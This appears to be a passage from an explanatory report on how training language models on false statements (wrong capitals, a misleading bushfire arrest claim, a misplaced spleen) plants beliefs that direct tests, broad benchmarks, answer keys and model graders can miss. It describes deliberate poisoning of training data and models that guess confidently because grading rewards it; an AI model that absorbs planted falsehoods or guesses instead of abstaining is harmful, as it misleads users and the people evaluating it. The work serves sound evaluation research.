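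Further training can damage a model even if the text is accurate. Tian and Rizoiu therefore paired each model trained on false capitals with a control, which started from the same model and trained on the same rows of text in the same order, but with the true capitals. The table shows averages over five runs with 1,000 added statements per country. The direct test checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the true capital or the false one.

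| Model | Direct test: false capital preferred | Game: false capital picked (twin, falsely trained) | Game: true capital picked (twin, falsely trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9%, 21.3% | 56.5%, 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6%, 5.6% | 88.7%, 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | 1.8%, 4.9% | 91.4%, 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4% | 2.4%, 6.8% | 84.7%, 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1%, 2.8% | 95.8%, 88.4% |
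| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1%, 13.4% | 88.1%, 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3%, 2.7% | 99.4%, 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6%, 6.4% | 84.2%, 78.9% |

On the direct test, the false capitals seem to have almost completely replaced the true ones. In the game, though, training on false capitals raised the share of false picks by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

Part of the explanation is that the direct test compares only two answers, so a tiny lead counts as much as a huge one. Pair accuracy exaggerated the preference for truth in Krestnikov's experiments in much the same way. The form of the question also matters. When choosing among all eight cities, the smallest model preferred the false capital 94.5% of the time. On single questions that separated the two capitals, its answers favored the false side only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for truthfully trained models.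 The model had learned to complete a sentence about the capital much better than it had learned to use the new fact.

The direct test can also miss an effect. With 500 added statements per country, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so a developer would have judged those facts undamaged. Yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the 0.5-billion-parameter model's pick changed from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of the 18 such games for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Two truthful models differed in this way in only about three games at the smaller size and one or two at the larger.

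For facts that passed the test in the smallest model, the false capital was about a hundred-millionth as probable per token as the true one after truthful training, and about 86% as probable after false training. The true capital was still more probable, so the test result did not change.

Counting only the planted error would also understate the damage. After false training, Gemma picked the true capital 26.4 points less often but the false one only 10.3 points more often. The rest of the loss went to other cities. If two of the answers that distinguish Paris from Berlin point to Paris and two point to Berlin, one more mistake can make the overall pattern most similar to that of a third city, such as Rome. A reviewer would then see an error that seems unrelated to the planted one.

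A broad knowledge test can miss a planted falsehood. Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5 9B to place the spleen on the right side of the body, and it preferred the false location on all 12 targeted questions. Yet it scored 69.3% on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, compared with 69.6% for a matching model trained on accurate statements. Only six MMLU questions mention the spleen, and the falsely trained model correctly answered the two about its location. The original model had scored 77.4%, so a developer without the matching model for comparison might have blamed the drop on the false statements, even though training on accurate ones caused a similar drop.

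The training text contained a high proportion of false statements, about 35% for the two smallest models. The experiment shows that a model's direct answers and decisions can diverge, but not how often they do in commercial models.

### The number fades and the story stays

During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, police in New South Wales reported legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom were charged with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on the misleading posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text. They trained each version three times, and the posts made up less than 2% of the training text.

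The researchers then gave each model 12 prompts asking for summaries, opinions or public briefings about the fires. After the misleading posts, 15 of 36 answers asserted that police had arrested people for arson, compared with three after the corrected posts and one after neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 came from prompts that didn't mention arson. Only seven of the 15 gave the number as 183, while others gave figures such as 13 or 133. Searching the answers for "183" would therefore have missed more than half of the false accounts.

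The researchers varied the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts taught the story. Each row below covers 12 answers.

| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged | 0% | 0% |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 people charged | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

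The wording conveyed the arrest story even when the number was correct. A fact-checker that compared only figures would have approved the text in the second row.

The false number still led to wrong decisions after the model had mostly stopped repeating it. Tian and Rizoiu asked how many people were charged with deliberately lighting fires and compared the replies with thresholds of 50 and 100, as a decision rule might. The true figure is below both. Between an early checkpoint and the end of training, replies of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3, but wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Most of the early replies of 183 had become 133, which is still above both thresholds. The model trained on neutral text also made 68 wrong decisions, so its estimates were poor to begin with. The corrected posts reduced this to 48.

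Explaining the difference between the charges and the wider legal action in the prompt helped more. All 12 answers from the misled models then left out the arrest story, although three still gave a wrong number of charges.

### When correction restores only the answer

Leaving the false statements out of later training did not stop the models from repeating them. In one of the capital experiments, the models began 121 of 165 answers with the false city. After further training on text that didn't mention the countries concerned, the number rose to 146.

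In an experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, false statements replaced all the true ones about 11 capitals in the training data. After further training on true statements to correct this, the model preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons, depending on the run. But it won only 10.8% of games, slightly less than the 12.5% expected from picking cards at random. Otherwise identical models trained without the false statements won 88.4% after the same correction.

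The correction seems to have damaged the model's ability to answer true-or-false questions, and its earlier training on false capitals made it vulnerable to that damage. The model had won 81% to 94% of games before the correction. Afterward, it answered "true" to about half the questions whatever the right answer was. The results don't support the idea that it still favored the false capitals, since it picked them in just 25 of 825 games after the correction.

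The result is also narrow. In another experiment, where the training text kept the true statements next to the false ones, correction restored the direct answers and accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. Corrected Llama and Gemma models lost the ability to make decisions even if they had never trained on false statements. The clear effect therefore comes from three runs of one small model. Still, a developer who checked only the direct answers would have concluded that the correction had worked.

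### Why grading rewards guessing

Most tests of knowledge give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore never scores worse on average than abstaining, and it scores better whenever the guess has some chance of being right. A model that guesses 10,000 unknown birthdays will get about 27 right and about 9,973 wrong, and it will outscore a model that says "I don't know" each time.

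OpenAI's research paper on hallucination proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and taking t/(1 − t) points off for each error. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the choice of threshold makes a large difference:

| Confidence threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score for answering |
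|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but the break-even penalty for answering at 75% confidence is 3.

The ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error could do, which varies with the use and the user. OpenAI's paper therefore accepts a somewhat arbitrary threshold, as long as the instructions state it. It also recommends adding thresholds to the main tests that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test would leave those tests still rewarding guesses.

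### What a hallucination rate counts

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience that does penalize errors. As Artificial Analysis (2025) explained at its launch, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and abstaining scores zero. This matches a confidence threshold of 50%. The firm also reports a hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions).

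The rate measures how often a model guessed instead of abstaining, counting only the questions it failed to answer correctly. In fall 2026 it varied widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

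The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers are false. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of all questions. Argon answered 48% correctly and about 2% wrongly. The published results for Opus 5.5, a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, imply that it answered about 65% of the questions correctly and about 17% wrongly. It gave more correct answers than either Gemini model, but also more false ones.

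Which of the three did best depends on the penalty. Applying other penalties to the same answers gives these approximate scores:

| Penalty for an error | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 58 | 48 |
| 1 | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| 9 | −91 | 16 | 29 |

Each model comes first once. The last row shows that a ranking by "factual accuracy" includes a judgment about how bad errors are. It doesn't predict how the models would do on a stricter test, because they might have abstained more if they had known about a higher penalty.

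Different tests can also give very different hallucination rates for the same model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and later changed it, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI attributed differences of a few points to the model version, the testing setup and the run. Those factors can't explain a gap between 4.2% and 51%, so the two tests presumably measure different things.

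### Wrong answer keys

Suppose a test includes the question "In which story does Holmes say 'Elementary, my dear Watson'?" and the answer key lists *A Study in Scarlet*. A model loses a point if it correctly answers that the line isn't in any of Doyle's stories, and may gain a point if it has learned the myth.

Wrong answer keys are common enough to affect comparisons between good models. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer and the answer key gave a different one. The researchers could settle 63 of these, and found that the key was wrong in all 63 and the models' shared answer was right in 61.

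Looking for unanimous disagreement still missed 51 of the 85 wrong answer keys that an earlier expert review had found. Adding the 29 new errors brings the total to at least 114 wrong keys, or about 2% of the questions. A model with perfect knowledge would lose points on these questions, and a one-point lead over another model might not reflect greater accuracy.

On harder questions, agreement among answers is much weaker evidence that the answer key is wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong*, when a model's eight answers to a question in the hardest medical set all agreed, the shared answer was wrong according to the key 79.0% of the time. Models can answer most MMLU questions correctly, so if every model's answer to one of them is marked wrong, the key is probably bad. On subjects that models have learned little about, they may all make the same mistake.

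*From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit the answer keys of 612 medical questions. Most were questions that leading models disagreed on or that all 12 tested models had missed. A second reviewer tried to defend each key that the auditor had criticized. The two rejected 125 keys but considered only 22 plainly wrong. The others were mostly ambiguous or had an equally good alternative. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and barely changed the ranking, so the flaws affected estimates of each model's accuracy more than comparisons between models.

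Automated audits also need checking. For *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), software compared repeated exam questions and flagged 27 groups whose official answer keys seemed to conflict. People examined them and found only two real conflicts. Fourteen of the questions referred to pictures missing from the extracted text, so questions with the same wording had different right answers.

An answer key can also preserve an error that its official source has since corrected. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on 59 questions whose answers changed when an official text was corrected. In 57% of responses, the models gave neither the original nor the corrected answer. In the rest, they gave the original, erroneous answer 45% of the time. For example, all five wrongly described a safety test for food packaging as optional under an EU regulation.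 A model said it did not know in only one of the 295 responses. With an answer key based on the first published text, the test would have counted the errors as correct.

### Graders that share the mistake

Even with a correct answer key, a person or program must decide whether a free-form answer matches it. Tian and Rizoiu show how much this decision can affect the result. They asked a Llama model trained on false information for 12 capitals, and found one false answer when they counted only those consisting solely of the false capital's name. When they also counted complete sentences naming the false capital, six of the same 12 answers were false. When they instead asked the model to answer in a sentence, they counted 11 false answers.

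Software that only searches for the false city's name would make other mistakes, because an answer can mention Berlin to reject it. Two people therefore labeled 660 answers about capitals, taken from other runs, without knowing how the models had been trained. They agreed on 656.

Most developers use a language model as the grader because it costs much less than human grading. According to OpenAI's paper, such a grader may mark a confident wrong answer as correct. This is especially likely if the grader has no answer key and learned the same falsehood as the model it is grading. The correlated errors described earlier can then distort comparisons as well as raise scores.

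Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions, and the grader rejects 5% of each model's right answers. It accepts 40% of the first model's errors, because it makes many of the same ones, but only 20% of the second's. The first model's measured accuracy is 84% (76% from right answers plus 8% from accepted errors), and the second's is 80% (76% plus 4%). The four-point lead comes entirely from the choice of grader. A developer could detect this by having people regrade a random sample of each model's answers, including ones the grader accepted.

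### Answers that change from day to day

A chatbot that answers a question correctly on 95% of days will be wrong on three or four days out of 70. Testers who ask it only once will probably record the chatbot as reliable. Full Fact's staff scored the ten weeks of daily chatbot answers described earlier for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. They found clear failures of consistency in a handful of cases, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

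The problem also appears outside news and public affairs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions arranged in families of four related prompts. The best five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across a family. If errors are independent, a model that gets each of four questions right 97% of the time will get all four right only about 89% of the time. Most of the remaining errors involved reading images, so these figures are better evidence of reliability in general than of factual knowledge.

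A large test can have a stable average even if individual answers change. In the current AA-Omniscience, a model answers each of 3,000 questions once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate therefore has a margin of error of about two points. But someone asking about a drug or a benefit needs to know whether the chatbot would give the same answer tomorrow, and asking each question once can't show that.

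### What an adequate test would include

To test whether a source tag keeps a model from learning a fake biography that presents Sherlock Holmes as a real Victorian, a developer should train some models on the biography with the tag, some on the biography without it, and some on an equally long text that correctly describes Holmes as Doyle's creation. Each version needs several runs because any single run could be misleading. In the bushfire experiment, three runs on the same posts produced two, five and eight false accounts out of 12.

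Asking the model directly whether Holmes existed is not enough. The developer should also request a history of Victorian detectives, without mentioning Holmes in the prompt, and set a task that depends on whether he existed, such as choosing which archives a researcher should visit. Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth include tasks like these. Graders should record the claim that Holmes was real separately from details such as his address or date of birth, because the model may still treat him as real after it stops reproducing those details. The developer should also ask about real Victorians, in case the model has learned to deny that anyone existed.

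The test instructions should state the penalty for wrong answers, and the results should report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately so that readers can apply a different penalty. The answer key should come from Doyle's texts and historical records, with people checking disputed items. People should also grade a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Testers should ask each question in several wordings and on several days, and repeat the whole test after any attempt to correct the model.

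Developers can afford to finetune a small model several times to compare the results, but few could afford to pretrain a large model several times. Most would have to run the matched comparison on smaller models and use the decision tasks, repeated questions and human grading on the large one.
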